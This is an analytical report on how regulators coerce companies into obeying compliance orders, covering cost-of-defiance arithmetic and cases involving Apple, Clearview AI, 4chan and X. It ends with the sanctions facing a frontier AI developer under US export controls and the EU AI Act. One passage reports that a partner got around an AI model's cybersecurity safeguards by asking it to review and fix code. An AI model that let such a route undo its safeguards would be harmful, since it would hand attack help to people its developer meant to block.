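In *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998), the House of Lords held that a man prosecuted for smoking on a train could argue in his defence that the smoking ban was unlawful, although he lost because the ban was lawful. Lord Irvine thought it would be inconsistent with the rule of law for one court to convict someone of breaking a byelaw and another to strike down the byelaw the next day, leaving the conviction in place. Defendants must prove on the balance of probabilities that the rule is invalid, and Parliament can take the defence away.

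A company prosecuted for defying a compliance order may be unable to argue in its defence that the order was unlawful. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to let Peter Wicks defend himself by attacking the motives behind a planning notice. isurv's *R v Wicks (Peter Edward)* explains that the notice was formally valid and no court had quashed it. *Boddington* distinguished that case because the council had addressed the notice to Wicks personally and he had ample opportunity to appeal. A chemical company that ignores a safety notice is probably closer to Wicks than to the smoker in *Boddington*, since it too could have appealed.

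### Asking for a stay

A company that thinks an order is unlawful can ask a court to stay, or suspend, the order during review. American courts usually consider the four factors set out by the Supreme Court in *Nken v. Holder* (2009): whether the company has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and the public interest.

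Lost income does not normally count as irreparable harm, because a court can award money later. But a company often cannot recover its losses from the government, so some judges treat them as irreparable. In *Yakus* the Court stressed that nobody has a right to a stay. A judge can require a private party to post a bond to cover the harm if that party turns out to be wrong, but no bond can compensate the public for wartime inflation or a gas leak.

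### A company with a 40% chance of winning

Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw a product that earns it $1 million a day. The company has a 40% chance of getting the order overturned, and the court will take 200 days to decide. Nobody will compensate the company for lost sales if it wins. It also has a 30% chance of a stay, and would comply for the ten days the court needs to consider one.

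If it complies under protest, it loses $200 million whether it wins or not. If it seeks a stay, it loses $10 million while it waits and has a 70% chance of losing another $190 million:

$10 million + 0.7 × $190 million = $143 million

If a company defies an order it thinks unlawful, it keeps the income it would have lost by complying but risks a sanction. Whether defiance leaves it better off depends on the size of the sanction and on whether the company still owes it after successfully challenging the order.

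| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Comply under protest | $200 million |
| Seek a stay, and comply if the court refuses | $143 million |
| Defy: $53,088 a day, owed only if the order stands | $6.4 million |
| Defy: $1.25 million a day, owed only if the order stands | $150 million |
| Defy: $1.25 million a day, owed even if the order falls | $250 million |

The FTC's maximum penalty of $53,088 a day hardly matters. At $1.25 million a day, defying the order is still cheaper than complying if winning in court cancels the penalty, but much more expensive if it does not.

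More generally, if the company earns *g* a day and has a chance *p* of overturning the order, a penalty that disappears when the company wins makes compliance cheaper only if the daily rate exceeds:

*g* ÷ (1 − *p*)

That is about $1.67 million a day here. If the company thought it had a 90% chance of winning the appeal, it would be $10 million. A penalty that the company owes even if it wins needs to exceed only $1 million a day, however confident the company is. This is a practical argument for the collateral bar rule, because executives may greatly overestimate their chances in court.

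A doubling fine gives the company less reason to keep defying the order while the case is pending. If the fine starts at $50,000 and the company will owe it only if the order stands, then from the seventh day on, each day's expected fine exceeds that day's income. The company might therefore defy the order for a week, but not for 200 days.

A good-faith defence has the opposite effect. A company with a 40% chance of winning probably has reasonable grounds for a challenge, so its expected penalty for disobeying may be close to zero. That defence helped the Superfund orders survive GE's challenge, but it would be a poor fit for an order to stop a gas leak.

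Criminal liability is hard to include in the table. If the general federal statute on fines applies, the maximum could be $400 million, twice the company's gain. An executive who might go to prison is unlikely to think a 40% chance of acquittal a reasonable bet, and under a rule like the one in *Yakus*, the chance that the order is invalid may not help at trial at all.

Faster review would help the company without weakening the order. If the court decided in 20 days, complying under protest would cost $20 million, and the company would have much less reason to risk defiance.

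## Which sanctions make companies obey

Even a large fine may fail because the company never pays it. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has received nearly €100 million in European fines and kept operating. X owed Brazil only about $5 million, but it complied after Brazil blocked the platform for less than six weeks.

### The deterrence condition

A company that cares only about money will obey an order if each day of disobedience costs it more, on average, than it gains that day. If the daily gain is *g*, the daily penalty is *s* and the chance that the government eventually collects is *q*, the condition is:

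*q* × *s* > *g*

The gain includes the company's income from the forbidden activity and the compliance costs it avoids. The chance of collection depends on whether the order survives in court and whether the government can get hold of the money.

Delay also reduces the penalty's value, unless the debt earns interest. If the company pays *T* years later and can earn an annual return of *r* on the money in the meantime, the condition becomes:

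*q* × *s* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ > *g*

This table uses the earlier example of a company that earns $1 million a day from a product it must withdraw, but with a penalty of $2 million a day. Each row adds a weakness to the row above it, and all rows are calculated with a 10% annual return.

| Penalty | Expected sanction per day | Is obeying cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and immediate | $2 million | Yes |
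| 60% chance of collection | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Payment three years late | $0.9 million | No |
| Total capped at $100 million, 200 days of defiance | $0.23 million | No |

The cap weakens the penalty most. The company reaches it after 50 days, and further disobedience adds nothing to what it owes. Even if the company were certain to pay the full $100 million immediately, it would profit by disobeying for more than 100 days.

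### Prices and sanctions

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. A parking fee is a price, and a fine for blocking a fire station is a sanction. If a city raises its parking fees slightly, some drivers will park a little less. A sanction makes costs jump at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct, so most people stay on the lawful side and small changes in the sanction's size make little difference. But Living Economics' summary of the article, *Prices and Sanctions?*, points out that some people treat a sanction as a price and discount it by the chance of getting caught.

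To set a price well, officials must know how much harm the activity does, whereas to use a sanction they must know what people ought to do. A regulator that issues a compliance order has already decided what the company ought to do. Cooter's analysis therefore favours a sanction well above any plausible gain from defying the order, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate that gain precisely.

In *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations*, Landes proposed basing penalties on the harm to others, with an increase to account for undetected violations. A company whose gain exceeded that harm would break the rule and pay the penalty. Allowing that makes sense for a general rule that might accidentally forbid something useful, but less sense after a regulator has examined one company's conduct and ordered it to stop, because the company could overrule the regulator by paying.

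### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

In August 2021 the Dutch competition regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems. Apple would owe €5 million for each week it failed to comply, up to €50 million. A court upheld this part of the order in December.

Apple announced changes in January 2022, but ACM found them inadequate and charged the first €5 million. One problem was that Apple required developers to publish a separate version of their app for the Dutch market, according to Bird & Bird's *A swipe at Apple's power*. The penalty reached its cap after ten weeks. Apple submitted a revised proposal in late March, and ACM accepted in June that Apple had complied, as ACM's *Apple changes unfair conditions, allows alternative payments methods in dating apps* (2022) explains.

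Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in February 2022 that Apple seemed to prefer paying the fines to complying. Judged against what Apple gained by disobeying, the penalty of €5 million a week should have worked immediately, because Apple's commission from Dutch dating apps was almost certainly well below that. This comparison is more relevant than the one with Apple's total revenue, which was about $1 billion a day and covered a week's penalty in less than ten minutes.

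Apple probably cared more about the precedent. Regulators and courts elsewhere were considering similar rules, including in the Epic case, and a concession in the Netherlands would have made those rules harder to resist. A regulator that counts only the company's local income will therefore set the penalty too low.

It is hard to know whether Apple gave in because the penalty payments were adding up or because it feared something worse. Its revised proposal arrived at about the time the penalty payments ran out, when ACM's next step would have been a new order with new penalties. Apple also gave up little money at first, because it charged the dating apps 27% on outside payments, the same rate it later chose in the United States.

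ACM had separately objected to the commission itself, but a court suspended that part of the order. The District Court of Rotterdam upheld ACM's decision in June 2025, which exposed Apple to another penalty of €5 million a week, again up to €50 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Dutch Court Confirms Apple Abused Dominant Position towards Dating Apps* (2025). In March 2026 ACM postponed enforcement until six weeks after the country's highest administrative court rules on Apple's appeal. By then Apple had kept its commission for more than four and a half years, although it was not defying the order by appealing.

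### Clearview AI and fines that nobody can collect

Clearview has collected more than 60 billion images of people and sells a facial recognition service, mainly to police forces. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that it had broken EU privacy law. The Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview has not paid its fines, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*.

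France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, used fines both to punish Clearview and to coerce it. In October 2022 it fined the company €20 million, gave it two months to comply and threatened a further €100,000 for each day it was late. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and in May 2023 the CNIL charged it another €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of the daily penalty (IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*). Italy also fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. By April 2025 Clearview had neither paid nor deleted the data, and an Italian official was asking the FTC for help just to notify the company of the decision (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025)).

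The investigative news outlet Solomon (2025) found that Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the EU. The chance of collecting the fine is therefore close to zero, and multiplying it by ten would hardly change the expected sanction. American courts, by contrast, can reach Clearview's assets, and in 2024 the company settled a privacy lawsuit in Illinois in a deal that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million.

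A regulator that cannot reach a company can sometimes put pressure on it through its customers. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview about €30 million in 2024, it also warned Dutch companies that they were not allowed to use Clearview's services, according to TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*. This gives the regulator little leverage over Clearview, however, because the company sells mostly to law enforcement agencies outside the EU.

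In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where executives can go to prison for some privacy violations. Executives who travel to Europe might fear prosecution, but those who never go there have little reason to. No charges appear to have been publicly reported.

Clearview's position is different in Britain, where it is challenging the order. The UK privacy regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022 and told it to delete British residents' data. Clearview won its first appeal and lost the next, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. Clearview argues that the deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). If that is true, disobeying would preserve the value of the whole company, and Clearview could not afford a fine larger than that.

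### 4chan and Ofcom

The American web forum 4chan has about 1.4 million monthly visitors from the UK, roughly 7% of its total, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring demands for information. Daily penalties then raised the total to £26,000, but 4chan still didn't answer.

In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for failing to stop children from seeing pornography. It also set daily penalties of £500, £200 and £100 for three continuing failures. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026) reports that these could run only from 2 April to 1 June. They could therefore add at most about £49,000. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. He sent another when Ofcom repeated its demand in July, according to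 Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

In September 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom for lack of jurisdiction. The victory was limited, because the judge noted that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any British judgment in the United States, where courts need not enforce foreign penalties and generally refuse to enforce judgments that violate the Constitution. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) quotes these passages and says that 4chan has already "priced in" a British block. In Cooter's terms, 4chan treats even the loss of the British market as a price.

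Most of the 11 companies that Ofcom had fined by October 2026 had not paid, but nine had either introduced the protections it demanded or left the UK, according to its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, in LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines*. She considers this a better measure of success than payment, and she is right that unpaid fines don't prove that enforcement has failed. But her figures don't show that the fines caused the changes. Some of these companies may have acted because they feared being blocked, or because few of their users were British.

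Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that keeps breaking its safety duties, but not one that has only refused to pay a fine. A pornography site called Fapello blocked British users in January 2026, and Ofcom later fined it £600,000 for four months of earlier breaches (Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* (2026)). If Fapello stays out of Britain and has no assets there, Ofcom has few ways to make it pay. Griffiths wants Ofcom to have powers over unpaid fines and to be able to obtain orders against sites that have left but could easily return.

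### X in Brazil

Brazil used much heavier sanctions against X. In April 2024 Elon Musk, its owner, declared that X would stop obeying Supreme Court orders to block certain accounts, many of them belonging to supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. The dispute then escalated:

1. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined X for leaving the accounts up.
2. In August he threatened to arrest X's legal representative in Brazil, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, according to X. On 17 August the company announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations.
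3. He froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, a satellite internet provider that Musk also controlled.
4. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil, because it had not named a new representative.
5. On 11 September he had R$18.35 million transferred from the frozen accounts to the treasury. About R$11 million of this came from Starlink.
6. A change to X's servers briefly made the site available again, and he fined X another R$10 million.

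X reappointed Conceição on 20 September, blocked the accounts and paid what it still owed. On 8 October, Moraes lifted the ban on X. The fines came to about R$28.6 million, including R$300,000 in Conceição's name (A Gazeta do Acre, *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil*, 2024). The total was about $5.2 million (Sahmkow, *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X after platform complies*, 2024).

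The block probably mattered most. X had between 20 and 40 million users in Brazil, its third-largest market. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* attributed Musk's reversal to the loss of those users and the advertising revenue they brought. A block costs a company money from the first day, without the government having to collect anything. But Moraes used several sanctions at once, so nobody can measure the effect of each separately.

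The threat of arrest may have backfired at first, since X responded by closing its office, which left it without a representative. The closure protected the company only briefly, because Brazilian law did not let it operate without a representative. Moraes (2024) reasoned that the requirement exists to keep foreign companies from operating beyond the state's control. The Supreme Court confirmed in June 2026 that platforms must keep legal representatives in Brazil (Diario Libre's *Brasil endurece su ofensiva contra los gigantes tecnológicos* (2026)).

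These sanctions also harmed people and companies that had not disobeyed any order. Millions of Brazilians lost access to X, and Starlink paid most of the first R$18.35 million although the orders concerned another company. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Moraes, partly over his treatment of social media companies, and lifted them that December.

Punishing Musk proved harder than coercing X. Moraes opened a criminal investigation into him for obstruction of justice but closed it in March 2026 at the prosecutors' request. They had found no sign of disobedience by X, only "operational failures" that it had corrected, according to El Economista's *Juez archiva investigación contra Elon Musk por cuentas de X suspendidas* (2026). Prosecutors will seldom be able to prove deliberate defiance by a company that stays quiet, since they could not establish it here even after X's owner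 had publicly promised it.

Brazilian courts still rely on daily fines. In November 2026 the electoral court fined Facebook R$7.5 million for responding late and incompletely to orders about its treatment of presidential candidates. The fine was R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for the next six (Hughes, 2026, *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*).

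### What research on deterrence has found

These four cases attracted attention because the companies resisted, so they are weak evidence of how most companies behave. Researchers have mostly studied that question by looking at violations of general rules.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed quantitative research up to the summer of 2012. It found little reliable evidence that new laws or punishments deterred corporate crime on their own, and better evidence for combinations of measures. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), by most of the same researchers, pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. It divided the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect.

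Punishment may still have an effect. Researchers defined corporate crime inconsistently, which makes their results hard to combine. Regulators also tend to punish the worst companies, so simply comparing punished and unpunished companies can make punishment look useless or even harmful.

Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack found stronger effects in their 2011 survey of research on environmental enforcement. Many of the studies followed individual factories over time and compared their violations before and after inspections and fines. Enforcement reduced violations at the factory inspected or fined and at others nearby. One of the main studies, by Shimshack and Michael Ward in 2005, examined water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined,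 so nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why inspections alone may not be enough to make companies obey. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator to increase inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 factories. Inspectors found more violations there, but the regulator imposed few additional penalties, and average pollution did not measurably fall. The regulator already reserved its most expensive sanctions, such as temporary closure, for the worst polluters, and the additional inspections mostly found smaller violations.

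Almost none of this research isolates companies that knowingly defied an order. Inspections deter ordinary violations partly by making detection more likely, but a regulator usually knows when a company has refused to carry out an order, and the uncertainty is about what the regulator can do next. The compliance figures in General Electric's case show that 4.6% of companies refused clean-up orders. These figures are unusually relevant, but they come from a single programme and do not compare different sanctions. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to fill the gap. The claim that a particular sanction makes defiant companies obey therefore rests mainly on economic reasoning and individual cases.

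### Whether criminal sanctions add anything

A criminal conviction can hurt a company more than the fine that comes with it. A convicted company may lose the trust of customers and investors, and may also lose licences or government contracts. Prosecutors also have investigative powers that many regulators lack, such as search warrants and grand jury subpoenas.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a company that failed because of a criminal conviction. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Such cases are rare. Gabriel Markoff (2013) looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none.

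Vikramaditya Khanna argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1996 that civil liability could provide nearly all the benefits of corporate criminal liability at a lower cost. Legislatures can give civil regulators strong investigative powers, authorise very large civil penalties and make the loss of a licence depend on a civil finding. The state would then avoid the expense of criminal procedure, whose safeguards exist largely to protect people from prison and other severe punishments that a company cannot suffer.

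Stigma is harder to reproduce, but Khanna did not consider it much of an advantage. If a conviction costs a company $50 million in lost business, neither the state nor the victims receive that money. A civil penalty that was $50 million higher would hurt the company just as much, and the state could spend the proceeds.

Later research suggests that civil penalties carry stigma too. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) studied how the share prices of British companies reacted when financial regulators announced penalties, and found that reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine. But these losses occurred when a company had wronged its customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties. A company that defies an order protecting third parties may therefore lose little business, and some people may even admire it, as Bolsonaro's supporters did when X resisted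 Moraes.

Khanna's argument is weakest when the state cannot collect a larger penalty. *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (Posner, 1985) argues that criminal law mainly exists to deter people who could not pay damages large enough to stop them. Clearview is in a similar position in Europe, because authorities there cannot collect its money. A conviction would not make the money easier to collect, and prosecutors would still need to get an executive into custody. Criminal law therefore adds most when the authorities can arrest a company's managers.

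The British government's Macrory Review (2006) drew on practical experience and reached a conclusion close to Khanna's. Richard Macrory, a law professor, found that regulators relied too heavily on prosecution, which was slow and expensive, so many breaches went unpunished. When courts did convict companies, the fines were often smaller than the companies' gains from the breach. He recommended administrative penalties large enough to remove those gains, with prosecution reserved for the most serious cases. Parliament adopted much of this scheme in 2008.

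Macrory also wanted regulators to be able to impose a financial penalty on a company that ignored a notice, instead of having to prosecute it. This would help when a company misses a deadline through poor management. Prosecution is much more appropriate when a company knowingly defies a notice, since he thought criminal law should still deal with deliberate and repeated breaches.

### Starting gently and escalating

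Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining these sanctions in a pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade the company, and most cases should end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

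The theory depends on severe sanctions being available, even if the regulator seldom uses them. A company that would otherwise ignore a polite request may agree to it if it knows it could eventually lose its licence for refusing. Starting gently also avoids antagonising companies that made an honest mistake and would have complied anyway.

The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes higher fines and closer scrutiny on factories that repeatedly violate air pollution rules. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) built a statistical model of how factories decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, and estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency stopped treating repeat violators more harshly and total fines stayed the same. The estimate comes from a simulation, not an experiment, but it gives some support for concentrating penalties on companies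 that keep disobeying.

Escalation works badly if the regulator has no credible next step. Moraes could move from fines to frozen accounts and then to a national block. ACM reached its €50 million cap and would have had to start again with a new order. Ofcom still has a severe sanction, blocking the site, but it needs a court's approval, and 4chan is apparently willing to be blocked.

The sanctions at the top of the pyramid may also be too severe to use. John Coffee described a "deterrence trap" in 1981. If a company stands to gain a lot and is unlikely to be punished, the fine needed to deter it may exceed everything it owns. A regulator may also hesitate to close a company that thousands of people depend on. The company can then ignore the threat, so the regulator needs an intermediate sanction, such as suspending one product or barring new customers.

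The other difficulty is time. A regulator can spend a month on warnings before it penalizes a company for missing a reporting deadline, but if toxic gas is leaking from a chemical plant, the regulator needs to begin with a shutdown order and have the next sanction ready in case the company refuses.

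## What regulators can already do to a frontier AI developer that refuses

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent an order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic took its two most capable models offline within hours. It obeyed under protest, so no court has decided what sanctions it would have faced for refusing. Even so, this is the closest any government has come to using the sanctions in this report against a frontier developer.

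### The letter about Fable and Mythos

According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks.

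Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, usually requires licences through published rules. Such a letter lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

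The order did not restrict American users, but it did cover foreign nationals inside the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. A Canadian engineer working in Chicago therefore needed a licence just as a customer in Toronto did, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them that evening.

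Two weeks later Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms at any time. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

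### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia.

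The second ground does not fit the order well, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the order covered foreign nationals from every country. A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. A customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, never leave the developer's servers. BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

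Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* addresses the objection that access to a model may eventually give away the technology, because foreign developers can ask it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this technique, called distillation. But the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laboriously copying a model should make access to it an export.

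Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He found its authority plausible, since model weights are clearly technology and answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might be too. That reasoning supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A court would probably have found it easy to uphold a ban on exporting the weights, but much harder to uphold a worldwide ban on asking the model questions.

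The government defended the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that an "is informed" letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

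Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. It said it had seen only a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix any bugs, and that other companies' public models could find the same vulnerabilities. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the American and British governments had both examined Fable before its release. Critics also suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and the company was fighting that decision in court.

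### No hearing before the shutdown

Anthropic received no formal hearing before the order took effect. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether he had skipped the consultation that the statute requires before the department identifies a technology for control.

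The Constitution sometimes allows the government to act before holding a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed federal inspectors to close dangerous surface mines immediately, because the operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Anthropic could apply for a licence or ask the department to reconsider, but it had no guarantee of a prompt, independent decision. Sacks says officials warned the company, but a private request to withdraw a product would not count as a hearing.

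Going to court would also have been harder than it was for the Sacketts in their wetland case. They relied on the general statute on agency procedure, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from it. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made both arguments in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, which removed much of the reason for a judge to rule on it.

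### What defiance would have cost

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* sets out the sanctions for breaking export rules:

- a civil penalty of up to $374,474 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater
- a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison
- the loss of the right to take part in exports

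These are the maximum civil penalties for 2025, which still apply. The government adjusts such penalties for inflation each year but could not do so for 2026 because a shutdown had stopped it from publishing the necessary price data, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

How much a developer would owe depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, including $4 million from 100,000 foreign customers. The developer cannot tell these customers apart from its American ones, so obeying an order to stop serving them would mean shutting the model down and losing all $10 million a day.

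| What counts as a violation | Maximum civil penalty per day |
|---|---|
| All the day's foreign sales together | $8 million |
| Each foreign customer's use that day | $37.4 billion |

Under the first way of counting, the developer would save money by defying the order even if it were certain to lose in court. The penalty would be twice its foreign sales, but shutting down would lose it those sales plus $6 million a day in American sales. Under the second, no developer could afford to defy the order for even one day. No court has decided which way is right, and a judge would almost certainly consider a $37 billion fine excessive.

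BIS seldom imposes the maximum penalty, but it did so after Applied Materials equipment went to China through South Korea without a licence. The penalty was $252.5 million, twice the value of the transactions, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

A developer might fear losing export privileges more than any fine. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a temporary denial order, without hearing the company first, to stop an ongoing or imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. It bars the company from any transaction that export rules cover and bars others from taking part in such a transaction with it. A frontier developer that builds data centres abroad or shares controlled technology with foreign engineers would be affected immediately, as X was when Brazil blocked it.

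Criminal charges require wilfulness, which would have been easy to prove. Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so anyone who then kept the models running for foreign users would have known that the department forbade it. The best defence would have been that the order was unlawful. The collateral bar rule would not have prevented that argument, because no judge had issued the order, and *Mendoza-Lopez* might have required a criminal court to consider it.

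A developer in Anthropic's position might therefore have had a fair chance of winning. But to avoid a shutdown that lasted less than three weeks, its executives would have risked up to 20 years in prison over an untested question of export law.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act involves more procedure and is less of a threat to developers. Its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

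Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer:

- comply with its basic obligations, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm on the scale of the whole EU
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Such a request is in effect a compliance order. The Commission must find that the failure was intentional or negligent, which is more than the FTC has to prove when a company breaches an order. For a company with a turnover of €73 billion, the maximum fine is €2.19 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for developers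 with a turnover below €500 million.

The same ceiling applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for those refusals, but Article 101 contains no such ceiling.

A developer that refuses an Article 93 request gets the safeguards in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) before it has to pay anything:

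1. The Commission sends its preliminary findings.
2. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal and confidential papers.
3. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
4. The Commission decides on the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel it, reduce it or increase it.

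If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The 21 days do not apply, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that model developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety enforcement. That law normally gives a company ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the company must get a hearing as soon as possible afterwards, a right Anthropic did not have in June.

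The power to order interim measures comes from the implementing regulation, in which Article 101 authorises the Commission to set only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining developers. A developer could argue that keeping its model off the market is neither. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that an interim measure is a quicker way to do so. To be safe, it could make an Article 93 request at the same time.

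No Article 93 request or Article 101 fine appears to be public as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as officials' first choice and formal powers as a fallback. Officials may have little alternative, because the unit that oversees the most powerful models is small, according to Christoph.

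### No daily penalty for refusing to withdraw a model

The Commission used daily penalties effectively against Microsoft, but it does not appear to have the same power over AI models. Article 101 lists factors for setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", yet it authorises only fines. The implementing regulation adds time limits for imposing and collecting periodic penalty payments, but it does not create a power to impose them. The drafters most likely borrowed the wording from other EU laws.

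In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Article 75c* of the amended Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, charge a company a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it obeys. The penalty covers AI *systems*, the products that people use, but not the models inside them. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company built both the system and the model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

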